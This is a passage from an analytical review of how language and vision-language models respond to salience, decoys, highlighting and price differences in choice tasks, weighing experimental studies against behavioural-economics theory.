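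The preference for A is mostly specific to that letter. When the researchers relabelled the products M to X, the first letter, M, gained much less. The preference for the top shelf is mostly a preference for the top of the image. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top. The models could name the letter on a given product about equally well on both shelves, so they had no particular trouble seeing the lower products. But on real photographs of shelves, GPT-6 Luna favoured the lower part of the image.

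An experimenter who always puts the highlighted product first, or labels it A, could therefore mistake one of these habits for an effect of highlighting. Kim and colleagues correct for the habits by estimating the letter and position effects on some shelves and subtracting them from the scores on others. They tested the correction on real photographs in which they had painted the labelled products grey, so that the model had no product to prefer. Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 45% of the time, compared with 9% if it had chosen evenly. The correction reduced the first letter's share to 14%.

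Two of the three researchers, Kim and Baek, work for Intellicia, which has a commercial interest in simulated shoppers. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes the platform that supplied ShelfSight's products. Retailers use the platform to test layouts, packs and promotions on simulated shoppers, and it builds on Parastore, a store simulator that Intellicia released. Intellicia's interest is a reason for caution about the paper's conclusion that vision-language models make good synthetic shoppers. It is less of a reason to doubt the effects of the frame and the letter A, because those effects are a problem for anyone who wants to use models this way.

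### Coloured backgrounds on web pages

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and changed only the appearance of one item. Four agents then scrolled through screenshots of each page and clicked on an item, with 50 trials for each version.

With no visual changes, the agents clicked the target item in roughly 26% to 36% of trials. A coloured background raised this rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and enlarging the item's card also raised it. Changing the text's colour or font had no consistent effect. Blurring the product image had little effect, but blurring the whole card, including its text, greatly reduced clicks on the item.

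The average for coloured backgrounds obscures large differences between colours. One of the agents, GLM-4.1V-9B, normally clicked the item in 28% of trials. A green background raised this to 77%, while one shade of purple cut it to 6%. The drop suggests that colour does more than make an item prominent, or that prominence doesn't always help. The purple may have made the text harder to read.

The chosen item was also always first on the original page, and moving it further down greatly reduced its clicks. The experiment therefore shows that colour can add to the advantage of being first, but not that it can make up for being halfway down the page.

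### How colour affects people

*The Role of Salience in Multialternative Multiattribute Choice* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 96 people. In most trials, participants chose between three laptops described by processor speed and memory. Sometimes one laptop appeared in a contrasting colour, such as orange on a mostly blue screen, and sometimes none did. On average, people chose a laptop more often when it was in the contrasting colour, especially when they decided quickly.

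To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of each person's choices and response times. In this model, the person repeatedly compares two laptops on one attribute. Each comparison adds to the running total of the better laptop and subtracts from the total of the worse one, and the person chooses the first laptop whose total reaches a threshold. Colour could either give the coloured laptop a higher starting total or make the person compare it with the others more often.

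The head start explained the results better. Hasan and Trueblood found a head start for the coloured laptop in 25 people, a starting bias against it in 4, and no clear effect on the starting point in the other 67. Adding the second mechanism to the head start improved the fit for only 4 people. A head start also fits the finding about quick decisions, which leave less time for later comparisons to outweigh it.

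A head start is a bonus for the whole option. It doesn't require speed to count for more than memory, so it differs from the change in decision weights that salience theory describes. ShelfSight's yellow frame could work the same way, by adding a fixed amount to one product's score.

All three commercial models favoured the framed product, while most people showed no clear response to colour. This doesn't establish that models are more easily swayed, because the people had two useful numbers for each laptop, whereas the models chose between photos with no prices and had only a vague request to guide them. A fair comparison would show people the same framed shelves.

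### When the mark is on an attribute

Highlighting an attribute is harder than framing a product. The simplest way to make price more prominent is to show it. In another set of ShelfSight pictures, Kim and colleagues put a price tag under each product and randomly set each price to 0.8, 1 or 1.25 times the list price. The commercial models could read the tags almost perfectly, but when the prompt only described a shopper in a supermarket, prices had no clear effect on their choices.

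The researchers then showed the same pictures and told the models that the shopper was "on a tight budget". Now a 1% higher price reduced a product's share by about 2.3% in Qwen3.8-Flash, 2.7% in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.6% in GPT-6 Luna. This is top-down attention, because showing the price wasn't enough without a goal that made price relevant.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested what they call information highlighting, using a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed for people. The player sees a table with five baskets as columns and three kinds of prize as rows. The table shows how many points each kind of prize is worth but hides how many prizes of each kind are in each basket. Before choosing a basket, the player can pay to open boxes in the table and reveal these numbers. In economic terms, the baskets are the options and the kinds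 of prize are their attributes.

In half of the games, one row was "on sale". People first opened a box in that row 58% of the time without the sale and 81% with it. With the sale, Gemini 1.5 Pro (98%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (93%) and o3-Mini (88%) exceeded the human rate, while most of the other five models tested fell below it. These models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show what current ones would do.

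The human baseline of 58% is strange. If the researchers picked the row at random from three, as they report, players should open it first in about a third of games, whatever their strategy. The difference between people and models on matched games is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Cherep and colleagues also found that all the models took bad offers more often than people did. Suppose the prizes are worth 2, 18 and 10 points, and the 2-point row is on sale. A basket usually holds three to seven of each prize, so baskets rarely differ by more than 8 points because of their 2-point prizes, but can differ by 72 because of their 18-point prizes. A sensible player would therefore usually pay full price to look at the 18-point row. People opened the row on sale less often when its prize was not the most valuable.

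It is doubtful that the sale counts as highlighting. It cut the cost of opening a box from 3 points to 1, which is a good reason to open that box when the prizes are worth similar amounts. The models played in plain text, with no colour or frame, and learned about the sale from a line listing the costs. With the sale, people's average earnings rose from about 169 to 179 points and GPT-4o's from 163 to 172. The lower cost would explain these gains, whereas merely marking a random row would give a player no obvious way to earn more.

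The bad offers still reveal a weakness, but it may be that the models choose information too often when it takes few points to get. To test highlighting, the researchers would have to keep every box at 3 points and put an asterisk beside one row.

Another part of the same study comes closer to highlighting an option. Before the player had opened anything, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket, for example "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" People took the recommended basket 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This is better evidence for the word "hypersensitive" in the title, since every model exceeded the human rate. However, the message was worded as advice and also revealed the basket's largest number, which is a real reason to favor that basket.

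### Longer descriptions and capital letters

In plain text, a seller can make an attribute more prominent by writing more about it. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one hotel room from each of a series of pairs for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and three other attributes. From 240 choices, they estimated a decision weight for each attribute and divided it by the weight on price. This gives the extra amount, in Hong Kong dollars, that the model would pay for the attribute.

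All three models put a higher value on club access than guests in an earlier human study did. The guests would pay HK$437, while the value was HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt described the club at unusual length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut this description and left only the mention of club access, the value fell by roughly half in every model, to HK$864 for Llama.

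They also tried the reverse with the harbour view, adding boats belonging to famous people and beautiful sunsets over the water. The value of the view almost doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two models. The increase for Gemini is more reliable because the other models' valuations of the view were already unstable. GPT-4o's valuation rose from HK$116 to HK$365 when the researchers only swapped the order of the rooms.

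These effects on decision weights are large, and salience theory predicts effects there, but more than length changed. A club with breakfast and cocktails is worth more than a club the guest knows nothing about, and mentioning sunsets praises the view. The added text about the view also appeared only for rooms with the view, so it lengthened the whole room description. The club is the cleaner case because its description appeared for every room, whether or not the guest had access. A test of length alone would state the same facts in more words.

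Capital letters avoid this problem because they add no facts. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), which studied question answering rather than product choice, changed the case of words in the prompt and measured both the model's internal attention and its accuracy. Emphasizing the relevant words raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points on two standard tests. Alternating capitals and small letters drew the most attention in every model, but erratic formats of this kind slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks. More internal attention therefore doesn't guarantee more useful influence on the answer.

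### Salience as important content

Researchers who study language models also use "salience" to mean the importance of information in a text. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking 13 models for summaries of different lengths and checking which questions about the original text each summary still answered. If even a very short summary answers a question, the model has treated the answer as important.

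Importance is different from prominence. A summary of a hotel booking might keep the price, even if it was in small type, and leave out a slogan in bold capitals. The two can still be connected, because a long passage about the hotel club might lead a model to treat the club as important. The model would be inferring this from the content, and could do so without responding to how the text is displayed.

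Trienes and colleagues found that the models' priorities were largely similar to one another's but only weakly similar to people's. A model's answers about what was important also didn't reveal what its summaries prioritized. If the same is true of choices, a shopping agent's account of what caught its attention is poor evidence, and researchers have to change the display and see what the agent buys.

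## Contrast: whether the size of a difference matters to models

Contrast, the first property of the salience function, depends on the numbers on a page, regardless of how they are displayed. The further an attribute lies from its average across the options, the more it should count in the choice. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain decoy effects, such as the one with the third bottle of wine.

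Suppose a shop sells a toaster of quality 30 for $20 and a better one of quality 40 for $30, where quality is again measured in dollars' worth of enjoyment. Each is worth $10 more than it costs, so an undistorted buyer has no preference. The average price is $25 and the average quality is 35, which makes price more salient than quality for both toasters. With δ = 0.7, the buyer multiplies quality by 0.7 and chooses the cheaper toaster, because its value is 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 and the better one's is 0.7 × 40 − 30 = −2.

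The shop then adds a toaster of quality 41 at $40. Few buyers should want it, because it costs $10 more than the $30 toaster and is hardly any better. But it raises the average price to $30, so the $30 toaster's price no longer stands out. Its quality now does, and its value rises to 40 − 0.7 × 30 = 19. The cheap toaster's price is still salient, so its value stays at 1.

If models choose the way salience theory says people do, they should give extra weight to large differences, and an option that a model never picks should still be able to change its choice between the other two.

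### Prices and ratings on a shopping site

Much of the evidence on large and small differences comes from ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent reads them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues used it to run over 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). All 17 models are more than a year old.

In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the best product in the cart. It read the pages as text only. The products came from the same category, and their ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points and their prices by at most 50%. In some trials the researchers added a sentence below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also ran trials on pairs with equal ratings, and then on the same pairs with the prices made equal too.

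The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for some of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | −2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 5 |
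| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 89 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not measured | 10 | 4 |

A higher rating added between 34 and 81 points in 14 of the 17 models. A lower price had a statistically clear effect of 15 to 34 points in 13 models. When the ratings were equal, the price effect rose to 50 points or more in 12 models. When the prices were equal too, the originally cheaper products lost their advantage, so the models had been responding to price and not to something else about those products. GPT-4.1 Nano was an exception throughout because it nearly always chose the product it saw first.

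The added sentences had their largest effects when ratings and prices were equal, up to 62 points in GPT-4o. The most effective sentence called the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site.

Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs, and only the added sentences had a statistically clear effect on them. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are much more biased than people, but the comparison is not quite fair. The human figures average over 30 people, and if they follow different rules, the average effect can be small even when each person is very consistent. Each model's figure comes from one system choosing repeatedly, usually with little randomness. Preferring a higher rating or a lower price is also not a bias in itself, especially when the instruction is only to buy the best product.

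### Which is better, or how much better?

The researchers gave six of the models pairs of products with small, moderate or large price gaps and roughly equal ratings, and other pairs with similar prices and varying rating gaps. The models were more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, but once it was clearly cheaper, a larger gap added little. Even a price difference of 100% had only a modest effect. Larger rating gaps also added little, except in Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers conclude that the direction of a difference matters more to the models than its size.

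A simple rule would produce this pattern: choose the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. Suppose one product is rated 86% and costs $30, and another is rated 84% and costs $20. A model following the rule would choose the first, and would still do so if the ratings were 94% and 84%, or if the second product cost $5. Price would matter only when the ratings were equal. Llama 4 Maverick comes close to this, with a price effect that jumps from 30 points to 93 once they are.

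For the same pair, the salience function instead implies that price should get the extra weight. The $30 price has a salience of 0.091, while the higher rating, which is one point from the average of 85%, has a salience of 0.006. If quality is proportional to the rating, the rating would become more salient only if the higher one were more than 1.5 times the lower one, 1.5 being the ratio of the prices. Ratings at most 10 points apart can differ that much only if both are below 30%. Models that choose by a small difference in ratings despite a large difference in price therefore do the opposite of what the formula predicts.

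Quality may not be proportional to the rating, though. If shoppers regard anything below 80% as junk, the step from 84% to 86% is a bigger improvement than the raw ratings show. Applying the theory would then require a separate measure of the value the model assigns to each rating, which ABxLab doesn't provide.

The basic version of salience theory differs from this simple rule, even though its weights jump suddenly. The point at which they jump depends on the size of both differences, and a large enough saving can still win on either side of it. Under the simple rule, no saving can make up for a lower rating.

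Few of the models follow the rule strictly. When ratings are equal and prices differ, a model following the rule would always choose the cheaper product and ignore the added sentence. But the sentence added 44 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and 42 in GPT-4.1, though only 2 in Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the agents' written reasoning. The whole rule was hard to find there, but the attributes the agents mentioned did match the ones that affected their choices.

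Instructions could change which attribute most influenced the models' choices. When the prompt said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models almost always chose the product with the added sentence, and price and rating lost most of their influence. When it said that the user distrusted experts, the sentence had almost no effect.

### A steep response can look like a rule

The response to larger gaps may also be flat because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a small saving already makes the model choose the cheaper product 95% of the time, a large saving can add at most 5 percentage points.

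Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided this problem by reading logits directly where they could. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. For the seven models with public weights, a formula that combined return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gap between the two answers, so the size of the differences clearly mattered in these models.

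Their estimates show that recorded choices could easily hide this. In Gemma 4, an advantage equivalent to one percentage point of return added about 1.5 to the logit gap. A portfolio with a 2-point advantage therefore has about a 95% chance of being chosen, and one with a 4-point advantage has a 99.7% chance. A researcher who saw only the choices would think that doubling the advantage had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same advantages give chances of 52% and 54%.

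ABxLab recorded the agents' choices but not their logits, so its results can't rule out a steep but graded response to the size of a difference. The conclusion that size hardly matters is therefore better supported for what the agents buy than for how they weigh the numbers.

A chooser with fixed weights also responds more to a larger saving, so a graded response is not evidence of contrast either. As with the wines, a test of contrast has to keep the two original products unchanged and add a third.

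### Decoy experiments on models

Psychologists distinguish several ways a third option can affect a choice. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose one option, the target. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect but better than the other option, the competitor, in at least one. In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a more extreme one makes it the middle choice. The $40 toaster is a case of compromise because it is slightly better than the $30 one.

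*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested for the attraction effect in choices between frying pans, phones, cars and houses. The score was the change in the target's share of choices when the decoy was added. GPT-4 scored 0.38 when the target was the more expensive product and 0.05 when it was the cheaper one.

Among the other models, Mistral-Instruct scored 0.24 for expensive targets and −0.03 for cheap ones, while Flan-T5 scored −0.18 and 0.20. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly increase how often it chose that product. GPT-4's low score for cheap targets might have a similar cause.

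In one of their experiments, DaVinci-003, an early OpenAI model, chose between houses, and the decoy's effect grew as the price gap between the target and the competitor grew. This could reflect contrast, but the prices themselves rose along with the gap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger gap from that of higher prices.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, studied the question in recruitment. In one prompt, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had to hire a nurse, and the two skills listed were described as equally important. One candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and another had 6 and 3. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, which is worse than the first candidate on both skills but better than the second on patient care. The researchers used all six orders of the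 candidates because both models strongly favoured particular positions or letters.

The decoy helped the target in all six occupations, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. In that case, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. In a further test using decoys with every combination of qualifications, decoys that were worse than the competitor helped the competitor, and decoys that were worse than both candidates made little difference. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect. A detailed warning about decoys did not reliably reduce the bias in either model.

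*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) reports four context effects in several GPT models: attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion. In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. In repulsion, the reverse of attraction, a decoy drives choices away from the target. People show all four effects too, though the decoy positions that produced them differed somewhat between people and models. The models' written suggestions and lists of pros and cons also changed with the options on offer.

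### Do decoy effects favour salience theory?

Many theories predict that a third option will affect the choice, so the useful cases are those where their predictions differ. The table shows which of the two original toasters each theory favours when various third toasters are added.

| Third toaster | Salience | Focusing | Relative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap | Tie | Tie |
| Quality 41 at $40 | Better | Cheap | Better |
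| Quality 35 at $30 | Better | Tie | Tie |
| Quality 25 at $25 | Better | Better | Cheap |

The toaster of quality 35 at $30 is an ordinary attraction decoy for the better toaster. It lies inside the existing ranges of price and quality, so neither range theory predicts any effect. Salience theory predicts one because the decoy raises the average price to $26.67 and leaves the average quality at 35, which makes quality the better toaster's salient attribute.

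The toaster of quality 25 at $25 is a decoy meant to favor the cheap toaster, but salience theory predicts that it will backfire, because it lowers the average quality to about 32 and makes the better toaster's 40 stand out. GPT-4's scores in the 2023 experiment fit this asymmetry reasonably well, with a large effect for expensive targets and almost none for cheap ones. But the test averaged over many decoys, and salience theory doesn't predict a backfire for all of them.

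The nurse choices are harder for salience theory to explain. Before the decoy arrives, the two candidates are tied. With the decoy, the average is 3.67 years of decision-making and 4.67 years of patient care, and each candidate's stronger skill becomes salient. At δ = 0.7, both candidates are then worth 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1, so salience theory predicts that they stay tied, but the models moved towards the target. The decoy widens the range of decision-making experience, the target's weaker skill, so relative thinking predicts a move towards the target and focusing predicts a move away from it.

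Focusing never predicts the standard attraction effect with two attributes. A decoy that is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor can widen only the range of the target's weaker attribute, and giving that attribute more weight hurts the target. Focusing can predict an apparent decoy effect when the added option is worse than the cheap toaster, as in the table's last row, but the competitor gains instead of the cheap toaster.

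Human evidence is inconclusive. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) found an attraction effect in risky choices that was smaller than earlier work had suggested. People also gave more weight to attributes whose range had increased, as focusing predicts, so something other than a change in range must produce the attraction effect.

One candidate explanation is ease of comparison. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) derives decoy effects without a salience function, by assuming that similar options are easier to compare. A nurse with 2 and 5 years (the decoy) is obviously worse than one with 3 and 6 (the target), but it is less obvious how either compares with a nurse who has 6 and 3. The easy comparison with the decoy therefore favors the target. The model also predicts that an option worse than both of the others will not affect the choice between them,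 which is close to what Valkanova and Yordanov found. It also fits their finding that, in GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender. Sharing a gender made them easier to compare, but gender isn't part of an average of qualifications.

A model might also draw conclusions from the list itself. If a shop sells toasters at $20, $30 and $40, a buyer who knows little about toasters might reasonably infer that $30 is a normal price for a decent one. That inference would favour the middle toaster even if nothing distorted the buyer's attention. This explanation is weaker for the nurses, because the prompt states all the relevant experience and how much each skill matters, so a third applicant adds no information about the first two.

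The models may also be repeating patterns from their training data. Textbooks and marketing advice describe decoy experiments, and the training data probably includes such accounts. A model that has learned that people choose the target might choose it too. Itzhak and colleagues found that models generally showed more bias after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They suggest that the data used for this later training may contain similar questions and answers. The increase counts somewhat against simple copying from web text, which the untuned models were also trained on. However, some untuned models could barely do the task. One chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

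Imitation would be a poor explanation if a model reproduced predictions that aren't part of the textbook effect, such as the $25 toaster backfiring. A model that had learned only the textbook effect should move towards the cheap toaster instead.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

All these effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whether or not a third is available. Suppose a model chooses the cheap toaster 60% of the time, the better one 30%, and a third 10%. With the third removed, the condition requires 66.7% for the cheap toaster and 33.3% for the better one, which keeps the odds at 2 to 1.

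Adding a third toaster to the prompt can change a language model's odds of choosing the first toaster over the second, because it changes the text that the model reads, which can change the logits for those two. The formula that turns logits into probabilities makes the odds between two answers depend only on their own logits, but those logits are fixed only within one prompt.

Buchanan and Foster tested the condition by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both others. Their score is 1 if the odds between the two original portfolios stay the same and falls towards 0 as the odds change. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.50. The models did worse on only one other test of rational choice, treating two identical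 portfolios alike, which most of them failed badly. Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with more return and less risk.

These scores don't rank the models by how easily a decoy would change their decisions. Llama 3.1 8B's logits respond so weakly to returns and risks that they have little room to change, while Gemma 4's respond about 40 times as strongly. When the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but stronger preferences, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 as the strength of the preferences quadrupled. In most cases the added portfolio changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original portfolios, but not which one it preferred. The choice could change only when the two were nearly tied.

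Buchanan and Foster suggest that the violations share a cause with the models' preference for certain positions, because the two scores are correlated. The correlation in their published figures is weak, at about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has one of the worst scores for position and one of the better scores for independence.

The score's main limitation as a test of salience theory is that it measures the size of each change in the odds but not its direction. Adding a bad portfolio changes the average return and risk, so salience theory allows the odds between the original portfolios to change, but it also predicts which of them should gain. A model whose odds always moved the wrong way would get the same score as one whose odds moved by the same amount in the direction the theory predicts.

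Adding an option can also change choices when there are no prices or qualities to average. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Jev sorted messages into categories, such as the kinds of request a bank's customers make. Adding one category changed Jev's top choice for 5% to 6% of the messages, or 15% if the new category was a copy of an existing one. When the choice was already close, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. The effect was just as large when the categories had neutral names such as "Option 37" and the original labels were moved into the descriptions.

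## Diminishing sensitivity: whether a fixed saving counts for less at high prices

Diminishing sensitivity, the second property of the salience function, means that a $5 saving should matter less when prices are higher. The standard example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In one version, a shopper is about to buy a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and the salesman says that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the calculator for $10. In the other version, the jacket costs $15 and the calculator costs $125, or $120 at the other branch. Both versions ask whether the reader would make the trip.

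In both versions, the drive takes 20 minutes and cuts a $140 bill to $135, so someone who weighs only time against money should give the same answer in both. But if the price in the first shop is the reference, the $10 price has a salience of 5/25, or 0.2, while the $120 price has a salience of 5/245, or about 0.02. Using the average of the two prices as the reference roughly halves both figures but keeps the tenfold ratio between them.

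People are more willing to drive to another store for the same saving when the item is cheap. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports that 68% of the original participants would drive for the cheap calculator and 29% for the expensive one. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on a large scale, gave the problem to more than 7,000 people and got 49% and 32%. The effect replicated, but the gap fell from 39 points to 17.

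Salience theory predicts this only if the shopper looks at the calculator's price alone, since the total bill is the same in both versions, and thinks of the drive as part of a longer outing. Compared with no drive at all, a 20-minute drive is more salient than the price in both versions, so the basic theory predicts no difference. If the choice is between a 60-minute outing and an 80-minute one, price is more salient for the cheap calculator and time is more salient for the expensive one. With δ = 0.7, a shopper who values their time at between $10.50 and about $21 an hour then makes the drive for the cheap calculator but not for the expensive one.

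### What models do with the problem

Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, each version of the problem 520 times, and it chose to make the trip every time. When they reversed the order of the answers, it still chose the trip every time for the cheap calculator and over 99% of the time for the expensive one. They found similar uniformity in six of the 14 psychology studies they repeated, and called it the "correct answer" effect.

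A model that always goes to get the saving seems to value every dollar equally, but a strong enough preference for going would hide any effect of the higher price. The test can detect that effect only if going is unappealing enough that the model sometimes refuses.

In *Cash or Comfort* (2025), researchers offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept various inconveniences, and estimated the payment at which each model would accept half the time. For one painful stimulus, that payment was almost €150 for GPT-4o, while four of the others began to accept at €1 to €5. One model might therefore readily make a drive for a saving that another would never accept. To test diminishing sensitivity, researchers could use this method to find the saving that makes a model drive half the time for a $15 calculator, and then for a $125 one.

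Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, got more varied answers from four models released in 2023 and 2024. They shortened the drive to five minutes to allow for inflation since 1981 and collected 100 responses from each model. They also used a pair of gambles to test diminishing sensitivity in a different sense. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, the term means that each further dollar of gain or loss counts for less. People tend to choose a sure gain of $500 over a 50% chance of gaining $1,000, but prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500.

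| Model | Typical human answers, calculator | Typical human answers, gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% |

The zero for Claude 3 Opus on the calculator problem doesn't mean that it was rational, because Bini and colleagues classed all its answers to that problem as neither rational nor human-like. Still, the table counts against the idea that one general insensitivity to differences between large numbers explains both results. Llama 3 70B always gave the human answers to the calculator problem and never to the other problem, and Claude 3 Opus did the reverse.

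The evidence from newer models comes mainly from digital twins, which are models given a person's answers to many questions and asked to predict that person's answers to others. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used GPT-4.1-mini to make twins of 2,058 Americans, and both the people and their twins were more willing to drive for the larger percentage saving. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, calculated from the same data that the effect was 0.97 standard deviations for the people and 2.22 for the twins. If the shares willing to drive centred on 50%, those would be gaps of about 44 and 74 percentage points.

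The twins exaggerated the average effect but barely predicted which people would drive. Within each version of the problem, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.009. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports correlations between −0.015 and 0.031 for six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Because a twin's answer is a prediction about someone else, it can show that a model reproduces what people typically do, but not that the model would waste its user's money in the same way.

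### Recognising a famous problem

As with decoy experiments, a model may have learned the typical human answer to the calculator problem from its training data. Bini and colleagues made the problem easier to recognize by keeping the original items and prices and putting both versions in one prompt, whereas Tversky and Kahneman showed each participant only one version.

Reminding a model of a bias can make it more likely to show that bias. Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors on three problems about gambles. In some runs, they also summarised prospect theory and warned the models not to make the mistakes it describes, which cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. A model that recognises the calculator problem might likewise become more likely to give the answer that usually accompanies it.

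Other results suggest that models behave differently when a test is unfamiliar. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the digital twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one.

Researchers can reduce the risk by changing the story. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), for example, replaced the bat and ball in a well-known price puzzle with a potato and a camera, and changed the amounts. The calculator could likewise become an $18 lamp that costs $12 across town, bought with a $150 blender. In a separate session, the lamp would cost $150, or $144 across town, and the blender $18. A model then couldn't simply match the wording, but it might still have learned the general lesson that people care about percentages. To guard against that, researchers need choices for which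 this lesson and salience theory give different answers.

### How models store numbers

Diminishing sensitivity might also come from how a model stores numbers. The property is based on Weber's law, under which the smallest difference people can reliably notice is proportional to the size of the things they compare. One common explanation is that the brain stores sizes on a compressed scale, such as a logarithmic one. On that scale, distance depends on ratios, so $10 and $15 are about ten times as far apart as $120 and $125.

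In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such a scale in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of values. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and measured the distance between the lists for each pair of numbers.

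In all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli analysed, the distances fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. In Llama, they correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear ones. Durations and physical distances gave similar results, as did numbers in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Cacioli suggests that the logarithmic pattern comes from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones, so an efficient code would give small numbers more room. This remains a conjecture because Cacioli didn't train a model on text with different number frequencies.

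Cacioli summarises other studies that reached different conclusions. Zhu, Dai and Sui found that simple linear formulas could recover numbers from a model's internal values, and concluded that the encoding is linear. Levy and Geva found that models encode each decimal digit separately. If models encoded prices digit by digit, a drop from $15 to $10 might look nearly the same as a drop from $125 to $120, because both change only the last digit, from 5 to 0.

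Cacioli reasonably replies to the linear finding that a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches, so a linear formula can still recover the numbers. The reply to the digit finding is weaker. The size of the numbers explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%, but counting digits doesn't test whether each digit has its own code. Cacioli's list of numbers also jumps from 100 to 150 to 200, so it has no pair like 120 and 125.

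The models' answers didn't always follow the compressed scale. Cacioli asked which of two quantities was larger, written in mixed formats such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5%, and 89% when one was three times the other. It needed a difference of about 20% to tell them apart reliably. That estimate is imprecise, but it is within the human range of 10% to 25%. Qwen's threshold was similar. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. With durations and physical distances, Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, possibly because the questions mixed units such as minutes and hours.

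### From stored numbers to choices

Even if models store numbers on a compressed scale, they may not treat the difference between $120 and $125 as smaller than the difference between $10 and $15, or give the $5 saving less weight at the higher price.

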